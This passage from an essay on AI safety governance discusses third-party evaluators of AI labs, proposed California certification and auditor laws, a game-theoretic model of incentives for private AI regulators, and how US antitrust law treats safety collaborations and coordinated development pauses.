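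The evaluators examine models, controls and, in METR's case, the pace of research, but none of the arrangements measures safety effort as a whole. A company could pass every test with a small safety budget and some luck, or fail one after spending heavily. A reliable measure of pace may be the most useful to a rival deciding whether to hold back, because a company that secretly abandons restraint gains most of its advantage by speeding up.

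California legislators proposed a more formal system in 2025. Under SB 813, as introduced, the state's Attorney General would designate private bodies to certify AI models, and the developer of a certified model would gain a defence against some lawsuits over injury or damage. A company that lost its certificate would lose that defence, whereas a bad report under the accord has no such specific consequence. The certifying bodies would report to the legislature and the Attorney General in aggregate, so rivals would learn little from the reports about any one company's effort. AB 1405 would require auditors to enrol with a state agency and allow anyone to report misconduct by an enrolled auditor. Enrolment was to start in January 2027.

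### Who keeps the auditor alert

An auditor may not try very hard to detect unsafe work. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models private regulators that the law requires AI companies to hire. Each regulator either pays a net cost of 1 to become good at detecting unsafe work, or spends nothing and detects none. Companies see which kind of regulator they face before they decide how careful to be.

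Suppose the government pays regulators a bounty of 1.2 for each unsafe company they catch, and companies behave safely only under a good regulator. A good regulator then has nobody to catch and loses the 1 it invested, while a poor one breaks even. Regulators stop investing, and companies become unsafe again. Bova and colleagues recommend paying every regulator 1.2 in advance and taking the money back if the regulator misses an unsafe company. A good regulator then earns 0.2 and a poor one still earns nothing, so investing is profitable. Any advance payment above 1 would work.

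The scheme is better at keeping an industry careful than at making one careful once it is already racing. A good regulator in the model catches an unsafe company with probability 0.6. If all companies are unsafe whatever the regulator does, its chance of keeping the payment is only 0.36 (0.6 squared), and it loses 0.57 on average. Good regulation would be worthwhile in those conditions only if the payment exceeded about 2.8. The government also needs its own inspectors to find what the regulators missed.

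More detection is not always better in this model either. With the paper's usual settings, a detection rate of about 0.6 brings what companies do closest to what society would prefer. Higher rates also slow companies down when the risk is small and the benefit of speed is large. This drawback matters less as the harm to outsiders grows, and it matters little for a technology that might cause a catastrophe.

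Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, which experts cited by CNA consider a threat to the evaluators' independence. Bova and colleagues expect companies to pay more to regulators that they think will judge them favourably. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. This removes the most obvious incentive to be lenient, but an evaluator that wants to keep its access still has a reason to be. Auditors who can build a reputation by catching companies out may have a reason to be strict, but Bova and colleagues warn that this works like a bounty, because it rewards auditors for finding faults and not for preventing them.

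### What competition law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) explains that courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal per se, whatever their purpose. Courts judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm.

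Exchanges of test methods or accident reports would probably fall under the rule of reason. An agreement to pause is much riskier. If several developers promise to stop work on a type of model until it is safer, a court could treat this as an agreement to restrict output, which is one of the classic antitrust offences. A company that pauses alone does not commit this offence, because it requires an agreement. The same distinction makes OpenAI's old charter clause awkward, because OpenAI could decide on its own to promise to stop competing with a safer rival, but a promise to help that rival needs the rival's consent.

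Antitrust law is strictest toward the arrangements that work best in theory, such as the lysine cartel's rule that members who sold more than their quota had to compensate the others. Using an outside auditor does not make such a scheme lawful. The citric acid cartel had one and was still illegal.

The argument for an exemption is that fear of prosecution prevents useful cooperation even where a court would allow it. Felstead notes that OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 but only those already on the market, possibly for this reason. Amodei wrote in September that some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

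Congress could extend either of two existing laws. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act places qualifying joint research under the rule of reason and limits damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead would amend it to allow restrictions that demonstrably reduce a risk, through a transparent, reviewable and time-limited process. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts exchanges about cyber threats from antitrust law, and Congress could add a similar exemption for dangers from frontier models. Without new legislation, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission could restore the guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024. Companies can also ask the Department in advance for its view of a specific plan.

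One argument against an exemption is that a pause restricts supply whatever its motive. Customers wait longer and may pay more, and firms that profit from this have a reason to exaggerate the danger. Tsoy's model also implies that allowing firms to agree on safety spending could reduce it. Regular meetings about standards would give a few large companies a chance to discuss prices or write rules that small competitors cannot meet. These are good reasons to keep any exemption narrow, but they are weaker objections to one that covers only pauses after a specific danger has appeared.

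Under a narrow exemption, someone must decide whether the danger is real and whether the pause has lasted longer than the danger requires. The companies cannot decide this themselves, because they are the ones asking for permission. An embedded evaluator could supply the evidence, but a court or agency would need to see much of what Anthropic and OpenAI now keep out of published reports.
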